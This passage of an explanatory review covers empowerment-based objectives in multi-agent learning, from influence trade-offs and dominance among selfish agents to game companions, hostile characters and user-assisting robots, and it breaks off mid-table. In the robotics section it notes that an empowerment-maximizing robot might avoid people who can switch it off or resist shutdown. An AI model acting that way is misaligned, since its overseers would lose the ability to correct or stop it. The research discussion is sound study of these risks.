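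The paper also proves a trade-off. Over the same stretch of time, an agent's effective empowerment and plasticity satisfy

I(A → O) + I(O → A) ≤ m

where m is a limit set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. (The second term counts only observations that came before each action.) If Alice and Bob each choose between two actions for ten rounds, the limit is 10 bits. If Bob's influence over Alice amounts to 7 bits, hers over him can be at most 3.

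### When both agents seek influence

The same limit applies to the sum of Alice's influence over Bob and his over her, by the mirror result. The table gives their long-run influence when both choose between two actions at the same time in each round and see each other's choice before the next.

| Alice | Bob | Alice's influence over Bob (bits per round) | Bob's influence over Alice (bits per round) |
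|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Copies Alice's last choice | 1 | 0 |
| Copies Bob's last choice | Chooses at random | 0 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |
| Copies Bob's last choice | Copies Alice's last choice | 0 | 0 |
| Random in odd rounds, copies in even rounds | Random in odd rounds, copies in even rounds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To have influence, an agent must act in ways that the other can't already predict, and the other must respond. Each would do best by always leading, but if both do, neither has any influence. They can share influence by alternating, much as Fernando and colleagues' agents learned to take turns on the circle. Under the influence reward alone, an agent's only reason to take its turn as follower is to keep the other willing to follow later.

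The limit also covers a co-player's responses to everything other than the agent. A co-player with two possible actions can express at most 1 bit per step. If the agent's coin tosses determine that bit, the co-player's behavior can no longer reflect its own needs or anything else it sees. The agent then controls which action the co-player takes, even though both remain available. In Cleanup, by contrast, the influencer's movements gave information about apples, so a teammate could follow them while serving its own interests.

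Making agents more responsive would not ensure that they respond to anything worthwhile. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) computed policies that maximize plasticity alone. In a world with two states, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no effective empowerment. In a grid with two rooms, the agent went to the room where every action moved it to a random place, rather than the room where it could control where it went. If a co-player tossed coins, such an agent could copy every toss. The co-player would then receive the largest possible influence reward and the agent the largest possible plasticity reward, even if neither accomplished anything else.

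## Maximizing one's own empowerment among others: dominance, cooperation and standoff

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment is not rewarded simply for changing a co-player's behavior. How it treats the co-player depends on whether the co-player increases or reduces the range of outcomes that the agent can bring about and sense. Salge and colleagues describe zero-sum settings, where one agent gains only at the other's expense, settings where all agents end up with high empowerment, and settings where selfish agents settle into an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. There was no formal rule for predicting which of these results a given setting would produce.

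### The bathroom and the well

In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) used two small problems to show how much depends on the setting. In the bathroom problem, two agents stand outside a room that has space for one. They act one at a time, and each can stay put or go through the door. While the room is empty, each agent has two possible outcomes and therefore 1 bit of empowerment. Once agent A is inside, it still has 1 bit because it can stay or leave, but agent B has none because it can only wait.

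The agents' combined empowerment is highest when both stay outside. But A would then lose its bit if B went in, whereas A can guarantee its bit by going in first. If A is selfish and looks ahead, it therefore takes the room and deprives B of its only bit, even though A has no more empowerment inside than it had outside.

In the well problem, an agent that goes in can't get out without help. The agent at the bottom has no empowerment, while the one at the top has 1 bit, because it can pull the other out or leave it there. Both agents prefer to stay outside, so their interests agree. But if one agent is already in the well, the other has 1 bit whether or not it helps, so it has no reason to rescue the first.

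### A contest that leaves both agents with less

Capdepuy next let the agents act at the same time, in an environment where control can pass between them. Suppose A has control. If B stands back, A keeps control with probability 0.8 when it tries to and 0.2 when it lets go. If B interferes, these probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3. Interfering therefore raises B's chance of taking over from 0.2 to 0.3 when A tries to keep control. It also makes A's two actions harder to tell apart by their results, which lowers A's empowerment in that state from 0.28 to 0.12 bits. When B has control, the roles reverse.

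The table gives the long-run empowerment that follows from these probabilities, assuming that each agent tries to keep control whenever it has it.

| | B stands back | B interferes |
|---|---|---|
| A stands back | 0.14 bits each | A 0.05, B 0.17 |
| A interferes | A 0.17, B 0.05 | 0.06 bits each |

The agents face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by interfering, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither interfered. Capdepuy searched the possible policies and found a single equilibrium, where each agent has about 0.06 bits of empowerment, although each could have had about 0.15. He describes the contest as close to zero-sum, but the agents' total empowerment in the table ranges from about 0.13 to 0.29 bits, because they destroy more control than they take from each other.

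Shared interests don't guarantee a good outcome either. In another environment, both agents had high empowerment in one state and low empowerment in the other. Capdepuy found four equilibria, with 0.16, 0.23, 0.44 and 0.50 bits per agent. Two agents at the lowest equilibrium would have less than a third of the empowerment they would have at the highest, and neither could increase its own by changing its strategy alone.

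A mountain-climbing problem shows why cooperation can be hard to find. An agent at the top can descend to any of five lower levels, so the top offers the most options. An attempt to climb one level succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help from a partner just above, so the agents do best by taking turns to climb and help. When Capdepuy alternated between the agents, improving each one's policy for its own empowerment, the search cycled among solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits per agent. When he optimized both policies together for total empowerment, the search usually reached 1.55 bits per agent. He suspected that the selfish agents looked too few steps ahead, since helping a partner benefits the agent only later, when the partner helps in return.

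### Neighbors to sense and room to move

An agent may also need others nearby to notice the effects of its own actions. *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2007) describes agents on grids whose sensors registered only how many other agents were around them. On an otherwise empty grid, such an agent has no empowerment, because its sensor reads the same wherever it moves. In a packed crowd, it can't move at all. For each of three sensor ranges, empowerment was highest at an intermediate density.

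The researchers then placed 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid, each able to count the agents in the 7-by-7 square around it. Each agent moved toward whichever reachable count had so far been associated with the highest empowerment, and the researchers updated the empowerment value for each count after every million moves. The agents gathered into dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them like a membrane. Other runs produced clusters that pulsed or a grid divided into crowded and sparse regions. None of the structures lasted, because each new arrangement changed the values that guided the agents' moves.

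These patterns gave the agents very little control. In the plotted run, average empowerment stayed below 0.007 bits. In Capdepuy's later simulations, selfish agents likewise generally ended up with far less empowerment than populations whose behavior he had evolved to maximize total empowerment.

Whether an agent needs neighbors also depends on its sensor. Capdepuy found that in a small one-dimensional world, an agent that knew both its own position and its co-player's had the most empowerment when the co-player took up no space. A larger co-player blocked more of the agent's moves. A neighbor may therefore be only an obstacle to an agent with good sensors.

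### Other agents' actions as noise

On these grids, researchers could count outcomes or estimate their probabilities directly. Smooth movement is harder because a perfectly measured position could carry an unlimited amount of information. Empowerment stays finite only if the sensors are noisy and the agents' actions are limited in size.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (April 2026) adapts a model from telecommunications, the interference channel, in which several senders have separate receivers but disturb one another's transmissions. Each agent's actions are its signal, and its sensor, which registers part of its own future state, is the receiver. Other agents' actions reach that sensor as noise. At every time step, the method works as follows:

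1. It calculates where the system would go if nobody acted, and how far a small action by each agent would shift every agent's future state. This replaces the true dynamics with a linear approximation.
2. Each agent has a power budget, which limits the average size of its possible actions. Holding the other agents' spreads of possible actions fixed, the method finds the spread that would carry the most information from this agent to its own sensor. The procedure is called water-filling, because it pours most of the budget into the directions where the agent's effects stand out best from the noise.
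3. A new spread for one agent changes the noise that the others face. The method therefore repeats step 2 for each agent in turn until the spreads stop changing. At that point no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own spread.
4. Each agent takes the real action that most increases empowerment in the next state. A selfish agent increases its own empowerment, and an altruistic one increases that of another agent chosen in advance.

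Because the spreads in steps 2 and 3 are hypothetical, a co-player can lower an agent's empowerment just by being able to disturb the agent, even while the co-player sits still.

### Why restraining a co-player can pay

In the simplest case there are two agents, each with one number to control. Each agent's actions affect both sensors equally, and the sensors' own noise has a power of 1. If the agents' power budgets are P₁ and P₂, the empowerment of agent 1 in bits is

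E₁ = ½ log₂(1 + P₁ / (1 + P₂))

| Co-player's power, P₂ | Agent 1's empowerment when P₁ = 3 (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.12 |

With P₂ = 3, agent 1 would have to quadruple its own power, from 3 to 12, to get back to 1 bit. It could also get back to 1 bit by making the co-player unable to act. This can benefit agent 1 even when it takes most of its power. If agent 1 uses 2 of its 3 units to hold the co-player still, the remaining unit gives it ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, compared with 0.40 if it leaves the co-player alone. Agent 1 gains as long as holding the co-player still takes less than 2.25 units, three quarters of its power. The co-player's empowerment falls from 0.40 bits to zero.

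The agents can do better if they coordinate. If they acted in alternate rounds, each would have 1 bit half the time, an average of 0.5 bits, and neither would have to suppress the other. The arrangement is fragile, because each agent could gain by also acting during the other's turn. If both agents instead escalate, increasing their power equally and without limit, neither ever reaches 0.5 bits.

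They could also move apart until neither affects the other, which would give both 1 bit. Agent 1 does equally well whether the other agent has left or is pinned down beside it, so its objective favors whichever is easier to bring about.

### Two pendulums and a tendon

In the paper's pendulum experiments, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could apply torque only to its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. The empowerment calculation covered the next 1.3 seconds. Power limits were fixed, so agents could change how much their pushes mattered only by moving into different positions. An upright pendulum gives its agent a lot of control because a slight push decides which way it falls.

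The outcome depended on how much torque each agent had:

- When one selfish agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon kept the weaker one down.
- When the two had similar strength, both could rise together.
- When both were weak, neither rose. The researchers saw no selfish agent get upright with a torque below about 0.5.

Agents of nearly equal strength apparently rose together because neither was strong enough to dominate. Their cooperation doesn't show that they preferred it, since each generally had less empowerment when both were upright than a dominant agent had while holding its partner down. If this explanation is right, giving one of them a stronger motor could turn cooperation into dominance without changing either agent's objective.

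When the right-hand agent instead maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment, and the left-hand agent remained selfish, the left pendulum rose over a much wider range of torques than when both were selfish. The more torque the helper had, the weaker the partner it could lift, whereas under the selfish objective the same torque would have kept the partner down.

### Flocks that refuse to agree

The same method produced a standoff in a larger group. The simulation used the Vicsek model, a standard model of flocking in which agents move at constant speed and turn toward the average heading of their neighbors. Here, each agent could also add a turn of its own and sense its own heading.

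Without that added control, the flock soon moved in a single direction, and average empowerment fell as the agents aligned. A group of 125 selfish agents instead formed a band of two streams moving in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher than in the ordinary flock.

In another simulation with 100 agents, one leader maximized its own empowerment while all the others maximized the leader's. The followers aligned with one another, the leader moved against them, and its empowerment rose. The followers gave up their freedom to choose a direction so that the leader could move differently from them.

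The pendulums suggest why opposing its neighbors increases an agent's empowerment. In an aligned flock, neighbors pull an agent back whenever it turns, so its turns have little lasting effect. An agent heading directly against its neighbors is more like an upright pendulum, because the pull toward alignment amplifies a small turn to either side. By heading the same way as one another, the followers put the leader in this unstable position and themselves in the position where turning has the least effect.

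Agents that try to keep many futures open don't always oppose one another. In earlier simulations by Charlesworth and Turner, agents tried to maximize the number of different views they could reach, and they formed a cohesive, aligned flock. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* explains this contrast partly by what the agents sense. Changing only the agents' sensors may therefore lead to very different group behavior.

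Several simplifications limit what these experiments can show about learning agents. The linear approximation is reliable only for small pushes away from the path the system would take by itself. When an agent chooses its real action, it assumes that all the others will do nothing at that moment, so it doesn't anticipate resistance or help. The equilibrium in step 3 concerns hypothetical spreads of actions, so the pendulums' actual movements need not be an equilibrium. The agents are given the equations of motion and don't learn, so a weak agent stuck at the bottom never tries a new strategy, such as making itself harder to hold down. The physics is also so simple that an agent has few ways to affect another besides pulling on it or turning near it.

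### Co-players as extra actuators

Because this method treats co-players as noise, it also ignores the possibility of acting through them. A co-player that responds reliably can serve an agent as an extra actuator, like a second arm. In *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv pointed out that two agents acting on one environment have the same mathematical form as one agent with two actuators, since in both cases the next state depends on a pair of actions. They asked how much more the two agents can control if they coordinate their actions.

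One of their examples works like a lever that two agents push. If both push the same way, the lever goes that way, and if they push in opposite directions, a coin toss decides. Through the lever's position, the agents can convey at most 0.5 bits between them if they act independently, and 1 bit if they always push the same way. In the researchers' numerical searches, coordination at most doubled what a pair could control, and often added much less. For two agents about to bump into each other in a corridor, the gain was less than 0.1 bits, and when they were two tiles apart it was zero.

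Capdepuy and colleagues proved that if agents coordinate by following a shared signal, subtracting the information already in that signal eliminates the advantage of coordinating. An agent therefore gains most when it chooses the signal and the co-player obeys. The agent has 0.32 bits of empowerment if the co-player always pushes the lever to the left, and a full bit if the co-player copies the agent's push.

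As an example of what this means for the co-player, suppose the agent and co-player are on a grid, and each can move to any of four cells without blocking the other. The agent can send one of four messages along with its move, and it senses where both end up.

| What the co-player does | Agent's empowerment (bits) | Co-player's empowerment over its own position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the messages | 2 | 2 |
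| Obeys half the time, otherwise moves at random | 2.45 | 2 |
| Always obeys | 4 | 2 |
| Can't move, because it is boxed in | 2 | 0 |

The agent would lose 2 bits by boxing in an obedient co-player, so it has a reason to keep the co-player able to move, but also a reason to make it obey. The co-player's own empowerment is 2 bits whether or not it obeys, so an observer could not tell from that figure alone that the agent was deciding where the co-player went.

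The same incentive can lead agents to do things that achieve nothing. Belikov imagines two agents that gain empowerment by exchanging arbitrary messages, and compares this to people becoming absorbed in computer games, which also let players reliably control many outcomes.

Belikov lists competition, domination and an end to communication among the possible results when every agent maximizes its own empowerment. Rivals may interrupt an agent that has settled down with something easy to control, but he expects this to fail if the rivals are submissive or if the agents divide the territory and leave one another alone. He suggests making every action use energy, so that agents have to stop what they are doing to find more. This would also give an agent a reason to stop replying, which would lower its partner's empowerment. He offers these arguments for future experiments and hasn't tested them.

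### How far self-empowerment has scaled

An agent can dominate or recruit others in complicated ways only if it can find empowered positions in a complicated world. Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in such a world because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the exact calculation with two learned policies. The first learns skills, which are behaviors that a classifier can tell apart by their results. The more distinguishable skills it can carry out from a state, the higher that state's estimated empowerment. The second learns to reach states with high estimates. Each training episode starts with the second policy moving toward such a state, then switches to a randomly chosen skill.

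The survival game in which these agents built houses tracks 22 achievements, such as collecting a material or making a tool. After a billion steps of experience, the agents consistently reached seven or eight of them per episode without any reward for doing so. The best earlier exploration method based on intrinsic rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The agents gathered wood and saplings and made a crafting table before making tools, as one would expect if resources widen what an agent can do next. (Theorems on power-seeking predict a similar tendency to keep options open in optimal policies for many task rewards.)

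The sensor again determined what the agents tried to control. In the survival game, the researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from being able to lower its own health. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. When the sensor covered the robot's whole body and the ball, the robot learned to walk to the center, where it had room to go in any direction. When the sensor covered only the ball's position, the robot learned to walk to the ball, stay within reach, and kick or dribble the ball in different directions. If the ball were another player, the same objective would reward the robot for staying close enough to push that player in different directions.

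The robot's arena, the survival game and a third environment, in which a gripper moved blocks, contained no other learning agents. The survival game had scripted zombies and skeletons, which the agent learned to dodge and kill. A dead agent has no empowerment, so an enemy that can kill it is an extreme case of interference. Because these enemies were scripted, they couldn't negotiate, learn to keep away or become useful, and the agent could do little except avoid or kill them.

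Ji and colleagues' method can find empowered positions in a world with tools, resources and enemies, while the experiments on dominance and altruism used pendulums and flocks whose equations were known. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* lists training agents end to end on multi-agent empowerment as the most immediate next step. Such training could test whether a learning agent that can build a shelter would share it with a co-player, make the co-player work on it or lock the co-player out.

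## Adding a co-player's empowerment to the objective, with a plus or a minus sign

An agent that maximizes only its own empowerment may help or hinder a co-player, depending on the setting. A designer can try to control which it does by adding the co-player's empowerment to the objective with a plus or minus sign. A plus sign rewards the agent when the co-player has more options, and a minus sign rewards it when the co-player has fewer. Many of the experiments come from video games, where developers need both helpful and hostile characters.

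### Three quantities and their weights

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, wanted to build companions, which are characters that the game controls and that are supposed to help the player. Developers usually script companions in advance, and the scripts tend to fail when the game produces levels or rules that nobody planned for. The researchers' method, coupled empowerment maximization, needs neither a script nor a description of the player's goal. It uses three quantities:

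- the player's empowerment, E_P
- the companion's own empowerment, E_C
- transfer empowerment from the companion to the player, E_T, which measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player senses

Transfer empowerment is also a channel capacity, E_T = max over p(a_C) of I(A_C; S_P), but the actions belong to the companion and the sensor belongs to the player. Its purpose is to keep the companion where it can make a difference to the player. (The altruistic pendulum in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* had no such term.)

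The companion gives each available action a a score and takes the action with the highest:

score(a) = α_P · Ē_P(a) + α_C · Ē_C(a) + α_T · Ē_T(a)

The bars stand for averages over the action's possible outcomes. To calculate them, the companion first works out which states could follow once the enemies have responded, and finds the player's empowerment in each. It then considers every move the player could make next, treating them all as equally likely, and finds its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the resulting states. The researchers used trial and error to choose weights of 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.2 for the companion's own and 0.3 for transfer.

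Suppose the companion can stand beside the player's path, stand in a doorway the player needs, or walk off into an open room. The table gives made-up empowerment values, in bits, for each position and the scores calculated from them using the weights above.

| Position | E_P | E_C | E_T | Full score | Without E_T | Without E_P | Minus sign on E_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the path | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.70** | 1.40 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
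| In the doorway | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.80 | **0.75** | **0.25** |
| In the open room | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.50 | **1.50** | 0.50 | −0.50 |

With all three terms, the companion stays close to the player and out of the way. Without the transfer term, it wanders off, because the open room gives it more freedom and leaving doesn't make the player worse off. Without the player's term, it blocks the doorway, because obstructing the player also counts as influence.

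### What the companion did in the dungeon

Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the method in a simple dungeon game in which the player must get past enemies to reach a goal. Characters take turns, and each can move, shoot or stand idle. The researchers set out three duties for a companion: to keep the player able to play, to support the player without getting in the way, and to preserve itself so it can go on helping. They designed scenarios to test each duty.

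In the first scenario, an enemy was about to shoot the player. A dead player has no empowerment, so the companion killed the enemy whenever the weight on the player's empowerment was above zero, regardless of the other two weights. When that weight was zero, the companion had no reason to intervene.

The rescue worked only if the companion looked further ahead than the player had health points. In many games a wounded character moves and fights as well as a healthy one, so a shot that doesn't kill leaves empowerment unchanged. The researchers therefore had the companion calculate empowerment as if each action succeeded with a probability equal to the character's current health divided by its maximum. On the open grid from earlier, where an agent has four moves, this would lower empowerment from 2 bits at full health to 1 bit at half health and 0.5 bits at a quarter. With this change, the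 companion protected the player from injury as well as death.

With a transfer weight of at least 0.3 and the other weights at their usual values, the companion followed the player through a narrow corridor. A companion that maximized only its own empowerment would stay in the middle of the room and let the player leave alone, because it couldn't go north or south in the corridor. The player's term kept the companion from following too closely, so it preferred positions diagonal to the player, where it blocked none of the player's moves.

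The companion also tended to flee from the player, because it treated all the player's moves as equally likely, including shooting it. The researchers corrected this with a "trust" rule, which excludes from the calculation any player action likely to reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. They consider a rule of this kind strictly necessary for supportive behavior, whereas the health adjustment only makes up for a short lookahead.

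When enemies threatened both characters at once, the companion first saved itself and let the player take a wound, then killed the player's attacker, and finally dealt with its own attacker. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself instead. These priorities followed from the weights and from how much each character stood to lose, and no one had programmed them directly.

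This evidence is qualitative. The researchers built a few situations, watched what the companion did, and fixed the method when it produced unwanted behavior. They did not measure whether the companion helped players win, and no human players took part.

### The same machinery with a minus sign

In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues (2016) had already written the formula with a choice of plus or minus sign for each agent that the first one is coupled to. They argued, through thought experiments, that a minus sign can be useful. For example, a drawing program might restrict a painter to shades of gray for a while, so that the painter learns to work with them. They consider this teaching rather than sabotage because the restriction is temporary. But minimizing someone's empowerment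 gives an agent no reason to lift the restriction.

In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) used a negative weight on the player's empowerment to create a hostile character in an extended version of the dungeon game. The character's weights were initially −0.5 on the player's empowerment, 0.5 on its own and 0.1 on transfer. The researchers then changed the level, the rules and the characters' abilities without rewriting the method.

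| Set-up | What the hostile character did |
|---|---|
| Arena divided by a wall; the character can shoot | Stayed in its own half and shot the player if the player came in |
| The same, with much more weight on the player's empowerment than on its own | Left its half, then chased and shot the player |
| Platform surrounded by lava; the character can only move | Stood close to the player and blocked its moves |
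| The same, but the character can push | Pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back |
| The same, but it can also heal the player | Pushed the player into the lava, then healed it just enough to keep it alive there |
| It can fly and shoot; the player can only strike at close range | Escaped over the lava, then came back to shoot once the player turned away |
| Both can push and strike; one tile restores health | Took the tile when its own health was low, pushing the player off if necessary |
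| Floor triggers fire distant turrets | Stepped on whichever trigger would hit the player |

The healing case is the most disturbing. The character kept the player alive, but never with enough health to get back to the platform, so the player's empowerment stayed low. The character's own empowerment stayed up because it could still affect a living player. With less weight on its own empowerment, the character let the player die. Healing is normally a helpful action, so a list of forbidden attacks would not have prevented the character from using it to keep the player weak.

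For the hostile character, the researchers reversed the sign of the player's term, but they also changed the other weights, looked three steps ahead instead of two and left out the trust rule. In the doorway example, reversing the sign is enough to make the companion stand in the doorway instead of beside the path. Its knowledge of the player and its other two weights stay the same. To help someone, an agent has to know which actions would widen that person's options, and it can use the same knowledge to identify actions that would narrow them.

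The 2018 evidence is again qualitative, and Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, still describes both dungeon studies as observational. An Aalto University master's thesis, *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, later measured the effects in 39,240 games on 120 maps, in which a planning algorithm played alongside characters with different weights. The player scored lower alongside a character with the hostile weights than alongside one that acted at random, but supportive behavior did not emerge.

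This result counts against the idea that the two signs work equally well. One possible reason is that, without knowing a player's goal, it is easier to harm the player than to help it. Taking away most of a player's options will probably remove the one it needs, while adding options helps only if the player has a use for one of them. The companion scenarios may have hidden this difference because the researchers built an obvious way to help into each one.

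### Asimov's three laws as empowerment terms

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed similar terms for robots that work near people. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined robots that must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two. Robots can't easily apply such rules because words like "harm" are ambiguous even to people. Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate:

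- For the first law, the robot maximizes the human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser that was harmless to the robot blocked a person's way, and the person had the most empowerment when the robot stood in the beam.
- For the second, it maximizes transfer empowerment from the human to the robot, so that the person's actions can affect what the robot senses.
- For the third, it maximizes its own empowerment, which falls to zero if it breaks down or gets destroyed.

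Here, transfer empowerment measures the person's influence over the robot, whereas in the dungeon game it measured the companion's influence over the player. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction because control over something shared is limited, and a robot rewarded for its influence over a person would have a reason to take control away from that person. The robot can increase human-to-robot transfer empowerment by reacting reliably. In a simulation where the robot copied a person's movements whenever it could see them, transfer empowerment was highest where the robot had a clear view.

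A robot can react reliably to people without obeying them. One that always backs away when someone beckons provides as much transfer empowerment as one that always comes. Salge and Polani reply that people could learn which gestures produce which reactions and use them as commands.

The terms can also conflict. In another simulation, the robot shut down whenever it got too close to a person, so the person could stop it by walking toward it. Around the shutdown distance, the person's control over the robot's position raised transfer empowerment and lowered the robot's own empowerment. The third-law term pushes the robot away from anyone who can switch it off, while the second-law term draws it toward them. If moving within reach lowers the robot's own empowerment by 1 bit and raises transfer empowerment by half a bit, the robot will do so only if transfer empowerment has more than twice the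 weight of its own.

Asimov resolved conflicts between his laws of robotics by ranking them. Salge and Polani doubt that a strict ranking would work here, because two actions will almost always differ slightly in human empowerment, and the robot would then never consider the other terms. They also question whether a strict ranking is desirable. Under Asimov's laws, a robot would have to let every robot on Earth be destroyed if the only way to prevent it was to scratch one person. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights.

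They conjecture that the problem might disappear if the robot looked far enough ahead. Losing all robots would eventually reduce people's options more than a scratch would, so a robot that maximized human empowerment over a long period might protect itself and stay responsive without separate terms for either. The same reasoning could also lead a robot to resist being switched off, if it calculated that people would have more options with it running.

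Salge and Polani do not present their terms as a complete ethics. They regard them as secondary to whatever job the robot has, and name several obstacles:

- A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet or a fall, but it would oppose restrictions that benefit people only later, such as environmental laws.
- It would have to recognize people and know what they can do and what they can sense. Leaving something out of the model of a person's senses would leave the corresponding ability unprotected.
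- Exact calculation is impractical in complicated settings.
- A robot that learns about people as it goes may avoid them at first, because it can't yet predict them. They suggest that such robots would need something like socialization.

### Rewarding teammates for being responsive

Transfer empowerment can also serve as an extra reward for agents that learn together. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, wanted to correct a weakness of joint training, in which agents come to expect certain actions from their partners and stop paying attention to what the partners do. Each agent received the team's task reward plus an empowerment term, in one of two versions:

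transfer: E_T(s) = max over agent k's policies of I(a_k ; next a_j | s)

joint: E_J(s) = max over all agents' policies of I(all agents' actions ; s′ | s)

Here transfer empowerment measures k's potential influence on j's next action, not on what j senses, so it is high only if j would react. Joint empowerment treats the team as a single agent and is cheaper to calculate for large teams, because it doesn't need a separate value for every pair. (It is also a candidate for protecting bystanders.)

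The transfer version resembles the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, but it counts potential influence. In the orchard example, an agent that always moves earns no influence reward, but its transfer empowerment is still 0.53 bits because the co-player would act differently if the agent stood still. A team can therefore settle on a good routine without losing the transfer reward. The transfer reward also trains the agent that responds, whereas Jaques and colleagues rewarded the agent that influenced the other.

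In the first task, a speaker guided a listener to one of several landmarks. The easy version had three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version had six landmarks, only five symbols and six obstacles that the listener couldn't see. In the second task, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. The table compares the two rewards with social influence and with MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together. All figures are percentages.

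| Method | Listener reached target, easy | Listener reached target, hard | Obstacle hits, hard | Landmarks covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 92.0 | 40.5 | 49.4 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Social influence | 88.0 | 31.5 | 51.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1 | 61.1 | 31.1 | 89.9 | 43.3 |
| Joint empowerment | – | – | – | 95.9 | 13.3 |

Transfer empowerment made no real difference when each landmark had its own symbol, but it helped considerably when the listener had to follow the speaker's signals closely. Joint empowerment reduced collisions the most, because agents that crowd together have little room to maneuver. In a third task, with three simulated cars, it lowered the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on a road with obstacles. Cars trained this way gave one another room to merge.

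Van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the empowerment term rewards reliable reactions whether or not they are useful, and they rely on the task reward to select the useful ones. This works when all agents share the task reward, as they did in all three tasks. If the speaker had wanted the listener to hit the obstacles, a listener trained to be responsive could have been easier to mislead. The researchers also left cooperation with unfamiliar partners, including people, to future work, so the results do not show whether the agents would respond as well to them.

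## Assistants trained to maximize a user's empowerment

Guckelsberger and colleagues' dungeon companion weighed the player's empowerment against its own empowerment and its influence over the player. Researchers who build assistants for people have mostly dropped the last two terms and kept the user's empowerment, sometimes alongside a task reward. Much of their work has gone into estimating that empowerment where it can't be calculated exactly.

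### Helping without guessing the goal

Most designs for assistants start from the person's goal. Researchers often treat the problem as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. The machine watches what the person does, infers the goal and works toward it. The inference can fail if the person acts less rationally than the machine's model assumes, or if the true goal isn't among the goals the machine considers.

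In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed increasing the person's control over their surroundings instead. In their example, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to reach the place behind door C. A robot that wrongly infers that the person wants door B opens only B, while one that maximizes the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two doors would not add to the person's empowerment, because door A is too small for them and door D leads to the same place as C.

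Even an assistant that knows the goal has to decide how much to do itself. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can carry the person past them or clear a path. Du and colleagues' method is meant to train the robot to clear the path, so the person still decides where to go.

Goal inference has kept improving. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 people who operated a robot preferred a new goal-inferring assistant to the other assistants tested and to working unaided. Users complained that one of the others kept interrupting because it predicted the wrong goal, the kind of failure Du and colleagues wanted to avoid.

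### A bonus for the user's empowerment

AvE adds a bonus to the assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_task + c · E_user(s)

R_task covers general duties, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the bonus. Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could push the blocks to neighboring cells but wasn't told which cell the person wanted to reach. It estimated the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements of the person and blocks that resulted.

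The table gives the share of 100 runs in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in the successful ones.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
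| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, so both stayed stuck. An empowerment maximizer would push the block away because the block occupies a cell the person could otherwise reach. Du and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

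Goal inference did better when its list of goals was short and correct, since the person reached the goal sooner. The test also suits empowerment, because both scenarios begin with the person boxed in, and letting someone out helps with almost any goal.

### A copilot for a lander

Du and colleagues next tried the method in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player uses three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Estimating empowerment was too slow for training alongside live players, so they instead simulated ten random flights from each state and measured the variance, or spread, of the final positions.

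Variance can be a poor substitute. Suppose a craft can end up at positions on a line numbered from −3 to 3, with each possible position equally likely:

| Where the simulated flights end | Variance | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
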